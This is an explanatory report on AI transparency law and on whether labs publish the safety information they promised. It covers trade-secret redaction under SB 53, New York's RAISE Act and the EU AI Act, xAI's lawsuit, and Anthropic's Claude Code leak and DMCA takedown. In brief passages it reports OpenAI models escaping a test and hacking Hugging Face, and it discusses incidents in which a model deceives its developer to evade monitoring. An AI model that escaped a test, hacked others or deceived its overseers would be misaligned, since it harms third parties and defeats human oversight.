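US federal law has two main conditions for a trade secret, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have independent economic value because it is not generally known. California's test is nearly the same. Under the EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, the information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

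None of these tests depends on whether the public needs the information. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) explains that almost anything can qualify as a trade secret, including research ideas, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work.

A training method is the easiest case for trade secret protection. Suppose a lab finds a way to filter its data that halves the computing power it needs. A rival who learned the method could copy it immediately, so it qualifies if the lab has protected its secrecy. The mere fact that the lab filters its data probably doesn't qualify. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) says companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" details than for general descriptions, which reveal less.

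A dangerous-capability test result is harder to classify. Suppose an unreleased model can guide a novice through most of the steps of making a pathogen. The result reveals what the lab has achieved, and Hattingh notes that even the existence of a capability could be a trade secret if the developer would lose its lead by revealing it. That argument weakens after release, when rivals can test the model themselves. It is also weaker if the lab mainly fears alarming its customers, because under US law the relevant value is what somebody else could gain from the information. The EU directive's preamble is more favorable to companies, since it treats harm to the owner's business or financial interests as a sign of commercial value. In either place, a lab with a secret way of running the test could publish the result and withhold the procedure.

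A lab could have good grounds for withholding parts of an incident log, but not the whole log. An entry explaining why a training run failed could save a rival months of work. A description of how the lab's monitoring caught an AI agent breaking into an outside server might need protection for security reasons, even if it had no commercial value. But a rival would learn almost nothing about building a better model from an entry recording that the break-in happened and that staff took nine hours to notice.

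The lab is the first to judge what it can lawfully withhold, and often nobody reviews its judgement. Courts usually decide whether something is a trade secret only when the parties dispute it, so until then, as Hattingh points out, firms have an incentive to treat every doubtful case as a trade secret.

### What labs must publish

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Because the computing threshold doesn't measure danger, a dangerous model could fall below it as labs learn to get more from each operation. Each year, starting by January 1, 2027, a state agency must recommend whether to update the law's definitions.

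The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a biological attack or a model evading its developer's control.

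The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A lab can hide more by summarizing a document than by redacting it, because a summary doesn't show where material was left out. SB 53 partly addresses this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

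SB 53 does not name anyone who may demand the unredacted text. When Hattingh compared bills in four states in September 2025, California's was the only one that did not let the attorney general request the unredacted text. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a "compliant document", and a document with unnecessary redactions is arguably not compliant. But the attorney general would have to suspect that a redaction was unjustified without seeing the text it covered.

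New York rewrote its law to resemble California's SB 53. The governor signed the changes on March 27, 2026, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DWT. The grounds for redaction and the five-year retention rule now match California's. The earlier New York bill had let two state authorities request unredacted text. DWT mentions no such right in the new version, but a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking power and might use it to require access. Illinois has also enacted a transparency and incident-reporting law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

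EU law gives the regulator more information and the public less. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave sensitive commercial information, and anything that would weaken their safeguards, out of these summaries.

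In 2025 Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Refusing to sign does not exempt a lab from the EU AI Act, which lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate models itself. Officials who receive trade secrets this way must keep them confidential.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
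| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| What large labs publish | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | The same | Summary of training content; under the code, summarised frameworks and model reports where necessary |
| Who may see unredacted text | No official named | No official named; the new office may make rules | The AI Office |
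| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

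These rules may soon change. In November 2026, California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). But DWT notes that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that the California and New York laws are likely targets.

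### What counts as an incident

A short deadline achieves little if few events trigger it. SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

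The theft of a lab's most powerful model would count under the first item only if somebody was hurt. An AI agent that hacked another company could also fall outside the list if it injured nobody, caused less than $1 billion in damage and did not deceive its developer.

This gap mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the hack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not have helped. The EU code has a five-day deadline for serious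 cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of weights, and may well cover such a case.

New York does improve on California's rule for when the reporting period starts. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a lab gains less by delaying its own investigation.

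SB 53 lets labs redact the documents they publish, but it gives them no similar right for incident reports to the state. Those reports only have to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The public will see even less, because California exempts the reports from its public-records law, as does New York, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. Each state will publish a yearly report with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A reader of California's report might learn that labs had reported six incidents, but not which labs had reported them.

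### The constitutional argument against forced publication

A lab that objects to an American disclosure law can also argue that the law is unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. Applied to trade secrets, the argument goes like this:

1. A trade secret is private property.
2. Publishing a trade secret destroys it, because information that everyone has is no longer secret.
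3. A regulation that destroys property, or interferes with it severely enough, takes it.
4. The government must pay for property that it takes.
5. A law that forces a lab to publish its trade secrets without payment is therefore unconstitutional.

The Supreme Court accepted the first premise in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Some scholars dislike treating information as property, but the Court still cites the case with approval, according to *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026). The second premise is true of a specific recipe, but a general summary may not reveal any secret.

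Most of the dispute is about the third premise. A regulation that destroys all of a property's economic value can automatically be a taking. Otherwise courts apply the test from *Penn Central* (1978), weighing the economic loss, the character of the government's action and whether the owner had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that the government would leave the property alone. It is unclear which approach suits trade secrets. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of cigarettes. One judge in the majority thought publication would destroy all of the trade secrets' value. The other thought the automatic rule applied only to land, but that the law failed the *Penn Central* test anyway. Musser knows of no other case in which a court has struck down a whole statute for taking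 trade secrets.

A promise of secrecy strengthens the owner's claim because courts consider what the owner could reasonably expect. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides to register them. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto could reasonably expect secrecy for data it submitted while the statute promised confidentiality, so the agency could not disclose that data, or use it to approve competitors' products, without compensation. Monsanto had no such claim to data it submitted after Congress withdrew the promise. The Court also left the statute in place because companies could seek payment, whereas the Massachusetts law gave tobacco companies no way to do so.

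Hattingh fears that today's AI laws amount to a promise of this kind. If SB 53 lets labs redact every trade secret, however important it is to safety, labs may invest on that understanding and later cite it to challenge a stricter law. *Monsanto* limits the danger, since the government could still change the rules for information that companies submit later. But the *Philip Morris* court found a reasonable expectation without any explicit promise, because the law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. After a decade of unchallenged redactions, AI labs could point to a similar tradition.

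Governments also have defences. Musser notes that they may not have to pay for property they take in an emergency, and that courts have traditionally given states more room to regulate property to protect public health. Either principle might cover information about safety tests, but no court has yet decided whether either does.

### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The main test of this argument for AI has come from a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must address twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain personal information or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law has no exemption for trade secrets and covers models released as far back as 2022. The EU also requires a public summary of training content.

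xAI sued on December 29, 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported. The company argued that the law would take its trade secrets, force it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and leave it unsure how to comply. The next day it posted a limited summary that it said revealed no trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published summaries by January, according to Hattingh.

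On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had described the industry in general terms instead of identifying its own secrets. The company had not claimed, for example, that its datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling therefore left open whether forcing a lab to publish a real trade secret would be a taking.

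xAI came closer on free speech. The judge saw a "distinct possibility" that it would win on that point, though not the likelihood that a temporary block requires. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate, because they help people choose between AI products.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals about which data to collect. California replied that the company had still not identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. One of the judges asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, so the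 March decision is the latest, and xAI must still comply. Even a win for xAI at this stage would only block the law temporarily.

Hattingh expects SB 53 and the RAISE Act to be safer from a takings challenge than AB 2013, because they exempt trade secrets and serve a more urgent public interest. The exemption offers less protection against a free-speech challenge, which does not depend on whether the information is secret. California might find SB 53 harder to defend against that challenge than AB 2013, because a summary of catastrophic risks is meant partly for people who will never buy the product, so it looks less like commercial speech than a description of training data does.

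A dispute over two California climate laws suggests which disclosures the Ninth Circuit might let a state require. King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* reports that the companies' side argued that the laws compelled speech. In November 2026, the court let the state require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. If the court treated AI the same way, a lab would have a better case against publishing a forecast of catastrophic risk than against reporting an incident that had already happened.

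### Should labs have a narrower right to redact?

Writing in *Lawfare*, a publication on law and national security, Hattingh proposes two changes to laws such as SB 53. The first is a public-interest exception, under which a lab could not redact a trade secret if the public needed the information to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks or how the lab manages them. The lab could still redact the passage for another reason, such as national security.

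Under the other change, the lab would send its proposed redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who could contest them. The lab could then defend its redactions or suggest another way to inform the public, and would publish the corrected version. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' rules on fracking already let the government challenge companies' secrecy claims. The chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

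Perry Keller and Tanya Aplin argue in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency* (2026) that exceptions to trade-secret protection for areas of public interest would probably be uncertain, too broad and ineffective.

Hattingh's own draft shows why these worries are reasonable. Two honest lawyers could disagree about what the public needs in order to be "reasonably informed". A cautious court might read the phrase narrowly, while a broad reading could expose valuable methods that few outsiders would use. Unless somebody contests a redaction, the exception applies only if the lab itself decides that the public needs the secret, and the lab has most reason to decide otherwise when the public does need it.

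The challenge procedure answers part of this criticism, because an official would at least see what the lab had removed. Hattingh still considers the exception more important, since it would warn labs not to expect permanent secrecy. That is a good reason to pass the exception early, but the procedure is more useful to someone deciding whether to believe a lab today. Because the lab would apply the exception itself, readers could not use it to tell whether a redaction was justified or just convenient.

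Keller and Aplin would rather involve third parties and create public-interest stewards of AI transparency. These stewards might judge better than an attorney general's office whether a redacted test method mattered, but they would need a legal right to see the method, and someone other than the lab would have to choose them. A law could combine the two approaches by letting an independent body review redactions, an option Hattingh also suggests.

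Musser would rely less on disclosure. A law can set a standard that a model must meet, or make the developer liable for harm, without requiring the developer to publish anything about how it built the model. This avoids the trade-secret problem, but legislators must agree on a standard, and they often turn to transparency because they cannot agree on one.

### Showing a regulator instead of the public

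Many of the legal objections are weaker if a lab discloses its secrets to a regulator rather than to the public. A trade secret remains secret if the official who reads it keeps it confidential, so the claim that disclosure destroys the property mostly fails. The claim can still succeed if the regulator later publishes the information or uses it to help a competitor, as the Environmental Protection Agency planned to do with Monsanto's data.

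Musser suggests that a law could require labs to make submissions to get a licence, without promising to keep them secret. The government could then publish them later if the public interest required it. Some scholars think this would defeat a takings claim, but others argue that the government is not allowed to make a company give up its property rights in exchange for a licence. SB 53 and the RAISE Act instead exempt labs' confidential reports from public-records laws. That makes labs more willing to be frank, but it also strengthens their takings claim if a state later wants to publish what they reported.

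The free-speech objection is also weaker, though still possible, when a lab must report to the government rather than the public. In the xAI case, Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company speak directly to the public from laws that make it report to the government. Recent Ninth Circuit precedent generally applies the strictest review to the first kind, unless the speech is commercial. The vagueness objection is unchanged, because a lab needs to know what it must report regardless of who reads the report. The argument that federal law should override state law is also unchanged. Demands for internal records can raise a new objection under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches.

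Confidential reporting protects the public only if the regulator learns enough to act. Under California's SB 53, large labs must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Labs must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule". In New York, the regulator must agree to any such change.

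## Do labs publish the safety information they promised?

The five labs have published most of the large documents they promised, including safety frameworks and reports on their main models. But some reports came out weeks after the model, some did not come out at all, and others gave too little detail for outsiders to check. California and the EU now legally require some of these disclosures, but most of the record so far concerns voluntary promises that labs began making to governments in 2023.

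Missing safety information is a broken promise only if the lab had promised to publish it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), neither Google DeepMind nor Meta had published a detailed description of how its models should behave. Meta had promised one, but the index records no such promise from Google DeepMind, so the omission counts only against Meta's record of keeping promises. However, counting only broken promises would favour a lab that promises nothing, even though that lab may tell the public least. A lab can also publish what it promised in terms so vague that nobody could find an error in it.

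### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nine more companies signed later, but xAI did not. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched each company's own publications for evidence up to the end of 2024. A company scored a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met.

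The 16 companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%. The commitment to secure model weights had the lowest average, 17%. Its three indicators were cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of these, two other companies met one, and eleven met none, for a total of 8 points out of 48. The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which does not match the companies' individual scores. Meta was among the eleven, although it had less to guard because it gave away the weights of its main model.

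Companies promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting. They could meet the other seven privately and still score zero. The low score on weight security therefore mostly reflects that companies had not promised to publish this information, and a zero does not mean that a company left its weights unguarded. The public-reporting commitment is a fairer test, and even OpenAI missed two of its seven indicators, those on reporting models' limitations and appropriate uses.

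High scores can mislead too, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The commitments were also worded so loosely that two people scoring the same companies separately disagreed on about a quarter of the scores.

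Labs have since become more open about weight security. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that eight of thirteen companies disclosed measures against the theft of their weights, though it covers a different set of companies and prompted some of the disclosures itself. Its researchers thought companies could disclose this much with little or no loss of security, which weakens the argument that the subject is too sensitive to discuss. Laws are also starting to replace the commitments, which the companies had agreed to follow only until regulations covered the same issues.

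### What each lab has published since

| Lab | What it promised to publish | What outsiders got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reports on the abilities, limits and safety of new frontier models | Reports on its main models, but none with GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro |
| Anthropic | The same reports; a log of changes to its apps' system prompts | Both, with some details missing |
| Google DeepMind | The same reports | Reports, but the one on Gemini 2.5 Pro was weeks late |
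| Meta | The same reports; a specification of how its models should behave | Very little detail on dangerous-capability tests in 2025; no specification by June 2026 |
| xAI | Information about its models' abilities and risks; regular updates to Grok's published system prompts | No safety report with Grok 4; by June 2026, no prompt update since December 2025 |

OpenAI and Anthropic publish the most about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is about 28,000 words long, and the company issued six dated versions between May 2024 and December 2025. It also publishes test prompts that help outsiders compare a model's behaviour with the document.

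Until January 2026, the constitution Anthropic had published was far shorter than the document it used to train Claude Opus 4.5. The published version, from May 2023, listed 58 principles in about 1,200 words. In 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, extracted a document of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) from the model. Anthropic confirmed that the document was genuine and that it had used it in training, and published a new constitution in January 2026.

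A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before a conversation starts. Anthropic has published the prompts for its apps since August 2024. The programmer Simon Willison noticed in 2025 that the published versions left out descriptions of the model's tools, and the Future of Life Institute found the same omission in 2026.

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after two unauthorised changes to them in 2025. One caused political censorship and the other led Grok to make racially charged statements. The company promised regular updates, but by June 2026 the latest was from December. Either xAI had left its prompts alone for five months or it had stopped publishing the changes, and outsiders could not tell which.

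Meta's promise is more ambitious. In its current safety framework, Meta commits to publishing a specification that covers honesty, refusals and whether a model accepts being shut down. It then commits to publishing tests of how well its models follow the specification. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so Meta may have published the specification since.

Google DeepMind publishes neither a specification nor its system prompts. It and xAI agreed to give regulators both when they signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, so these documents may exist without the public seeing them. Google DeepMind did, however, file a detailed report under a voluntary G7 scheme, as did OpenAI and Anthropic, while Meta and xAI filed nothing.

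### Late and missing model reports

Labs usually report on a new model in a "system card" or "model card", which covers its abilities, testing and known risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google still hadn't published a model card a week later, but it did later that month.

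If Google had finished its tests before release, the delay may have come from writing and approving the report, which would be a failure of competence more than of integrity. But people used the model for weeks with no way to check what Google had told them. Earlier that year, OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the system card for it.

OpenAI gave a different reason for not reporting on GPT-4.1, which it released in April 2025. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. Whether this broke a promise depends on how the White House commitments are read. The version that OpenAI signed covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, when GPT-4 was among the best models available, the promise covers nearly every major model since. If it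 means the time of each release, the promise covers only a model that beats all its rivals on the day it comes out. OpenAI's explanation relies on the second reading and on OpenAI's own judgment of where GPT-4.1 stood.

xAI offered no explanation at all when it released Grok 4 without a safety report that July. It had never signed the White House commitments, but at the Seoul summit it had promised to be open about its risk assessments and their results. Fortune (2025) asked whether a report existed or would appear, and got no answer. xAI published a model card the following month.

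The problem continued into 2026, at least for special versions of models. In March, Parv pointed out in a forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card. It had done the same with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Parv had discovered the earlier gap after accidentally testing GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking.

The Pro version did much better than they expected. It scored 78.3% without tools on questions about scientific figures. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released eight weeks later, scored about the same with tools. Reading figures is not dangerous in itself, but the result suggests that a report on one version of a model can understate what a stronger version can do, so OpenAI could not fill the gap by pointing to its reports on related models.

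Other releases in 2026 did come with reports, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Reports too vague to check

A lab can publish a safety report on time and still leave out the details readers need to judge it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) noted that Meta reported testing whether its model could help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, but gave no details or numerical results. Readers could not tell how hard the tests were or how close the model came to failing them. Meta had carried out more tests by 2026, although the institute's reviewers still found gaps.

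The reviewers also complained that the thresholds in safety frameworks are rarely numerical. OpenAI's "High" level depends on whether a model would "significantly" increase a risk, and two honest readers of the same test result could disagree about whether it would. Numerical thresholds would not entirely solve the problem, because a high score on a biology test is only a rough guide to how much a model would help a real attacker. A lab could still state in advance which results would lead it to add safeguards.

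Longer reports also have gaps. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, concluded that Anthropic's card overstated how far outsiders could verify it and played down how the models had become less safe. Anthropic had also stopped disclosing some details about contaminated training data, and had added a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. Simula found similar safety regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

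Sometimes a safety report covers a model but leaves out the agents built on it. Many companies now sell agents, which combine a model with tools, memory and the ability to plan and act. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a survey of such products in which only four agents had their own system cards. Leon Staufer, who led the survey, said many developers focus on the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the agent's safety. A lab might therefore publish a thorough report on how a model answers questions while its customers use that model to run commands on their computers.

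### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures companies' openness in general, including about safety. Of its 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and how the company tests and releases it, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use.

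The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in the latest edition, from December 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, made others stricter and scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14. But among the labs scored in both 2024 and 2025, Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. All four faced the same new criteria, so the criteria alone probably don't explain Meta's fall. The researchers also found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose.

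Companies were most secretive about the properties of their training data, where they met 15% of the indicators on average. They met 25% of those on how much people use their models and for what, 26% on computing power and 29% on the models' wider impact. Labs mostly haven't promised to publish these things, and copyright lawsuits give them a strong reason not to discuss their data.

The risk indicators are closer to what labs promised. Only four of the thirteen companies tested their main model for risks before release and published the results at release. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the four, but Google, Meta and xAI were not. No company revealed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers could not tell how much of a good score came from memorization.

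Every indicator counts equally, so a company earns as much credit for disclosing the water it used in training as for publishing its risk tests. Reporting effort also affects scores, since companies that wrote their own reports for the index tended to score higher. Anthropic and xAI did not write one, so the researchers had to look for those companies' disclosures themselves.

A good score may also be weak evidence of good conduct. A company can earn some points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. It earns another point for disclosing a whistleblower policy, regardless of how it treats whistleblowers.

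### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries harder to judge companies' conduct. For the July 2026 edition of its assessment, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Ten indicators concern information sharing, including system prompts, behaviour specifications, incident reporting and frankness about extreme risks.

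| Lab | Score on White House commitments, end of 2024 | Change in Transparency Index score, 2024 to 2025 | AI Safety Index grade for information sharing, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | −5 | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | −14 | B− |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | −6 | B− |
| Meta | 67% | −29 | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | First scored in 2025 | D |

All three assessments place Meta behind the three leading labs, and the two that cover xAI put it near the bottom. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the assessments all rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves, and two researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index.

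The institute's overall grades, which cover all six areas, changed little between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C, while OpenAI fell from C+ to C. Meta rose from D to D+, and xAI dropped from D to F.

Besides openness, the information-sharing grade covers a company's lobbying on AI laws, whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A lab that published everything but opposed regulation could lose marks. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot fully check the index either.

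The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It did not try to grade companies' spending on weight security because they rarely disclose it. Eight companies still earned a point for weight security in the Transparency Index, but a company can earn that point by listing its security measures, which doesn't show whether the weights are safe.

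A lab can also draw criticism for being frank. OpenAI was the only company to disclose the timing of outside testing relative to its own use of a new model. It said the testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers criticised the delay. Other labs may have had the same delay, but the reviewers could not tell because those labs had not disclosed the timing.

Finally, a lab can publish every document on time while weakening the promises in them. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, a retreat reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Outsiders could identify the retreat because the labs had published both the old and new frameworks.

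## What did Anthropic's copyright response to the Claude Code leak reveal?

In the last week of March 2026, Anthropic twice published confidential material by mistake. News coverage called both incidents leaks. Anthropic then used copyright law to remove copies of some of the material from the web, and the removals also affected programmers who had copied nothing confidential. The episode is good evidence that Anthropic was careless about what it published, but much weaker evidence that it was dishonest.

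### Two exposures in a week

The first exposure became known on March 26. In *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that outsiders could access nearly 3,000 unpublished files in the system Anthropic used to manage its website. Uploaded files were public unless someone marked them private, and anyone could search the system without logging in. Anthropic closed access after Fortune contacted it. The company blamed "human error" in the system's settings and said its AI tools had played no part.

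Many of the files were old images and logos, but one was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet announced. According to *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), the draft called Mythos "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The draft warned that hackers would soon have models that could outpace defenders, and described a plan to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their software first. Anthropic confirmed that it was already testing the model with a small group of customers.

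Five days later, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which combines a language model with a "harness", the software that connects the model to other tools and gives it instructions and limits. Customers normally receive only the finished program, not the original code its programmers wrote. But this update included a debugging file that pointed to an archive of the original code on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. The archive held about 1,900 files and 512,000 lines of code. A security researcher, Chaofan Shou, quickly spotted it, and within hours people had copied the code across GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

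Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". According to The Star's *Anthropic rushes to limit leak of Claude Code source code* (2026), Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that releasing the software involved a few manual steps and the team had done one wrong. The company had already automated more of the process and planned further changes. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, thought someone had taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic is right, the safeguards failed to stop the leak even though they were working as designed.

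*Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025, and that Anthropic withdrew the software and removed the public code.

### How a takedown notice works

A takedown notice is a copyright owner's formal request that a website remove infringing material. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a website that hosts other people's files can avoid liability for their copyright infringements only if it removes material promptly when it receives a valid notice. No judge reviews the claim first, so a cautious host usually removes the material and leaves the two sides to argue afterwards.

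The sender must state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and swear that they are authorised to act for the copyright owner. GitHub's form goes slightly further than the law by also requiring the sender to swear that the information in the notice is accurate.

A user who thinks the removal was a mistake can send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury. The host must then restore the material within 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant goes to court. A programmer who did nothing wrong could lose access to a project for two weeks or more.

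The law also makes people pay damages if they knowingly misrepresent that something infringes copyright. But the Ninth Circuit has held that someone who honestly believed their claim is not liable, even if the belief was unreasonable. This gives a company little legal reason to check thousands of pages carefully before complaining about them.

### How one notice disabled 8,100 repositories

Each project on GitHub has its own page, called a repository. Anyone can make a "fork", a personal copy that stays linked to the original, and a popular project may have thousands. When GitHub disabled a repository, it used to disable every fork too. Because forks often differ from the original in important ways, GitHub announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that it would no longer disable them unless the copyright notice explicitly included them.

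GitHub now makes an exception for large networks. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* explains that GitHub applies a notice to the whole network if it has more than 100 repositories and the sender claims that "all or most" of the forks infringe as much as the original. A sender can therefore list a few addresses and take down thousands of repositories.

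Late on March 31, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice naming a repository that contained the exposed code, along with nearly 100 of its forks. Anthropic also said that most forks infringed to the same extent. In response to this single notice, GitHub disabled the entire network of about 8,100 repositories. Some reports, including *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026), incorrectly said that Anthropic had sent 8,100 notices.

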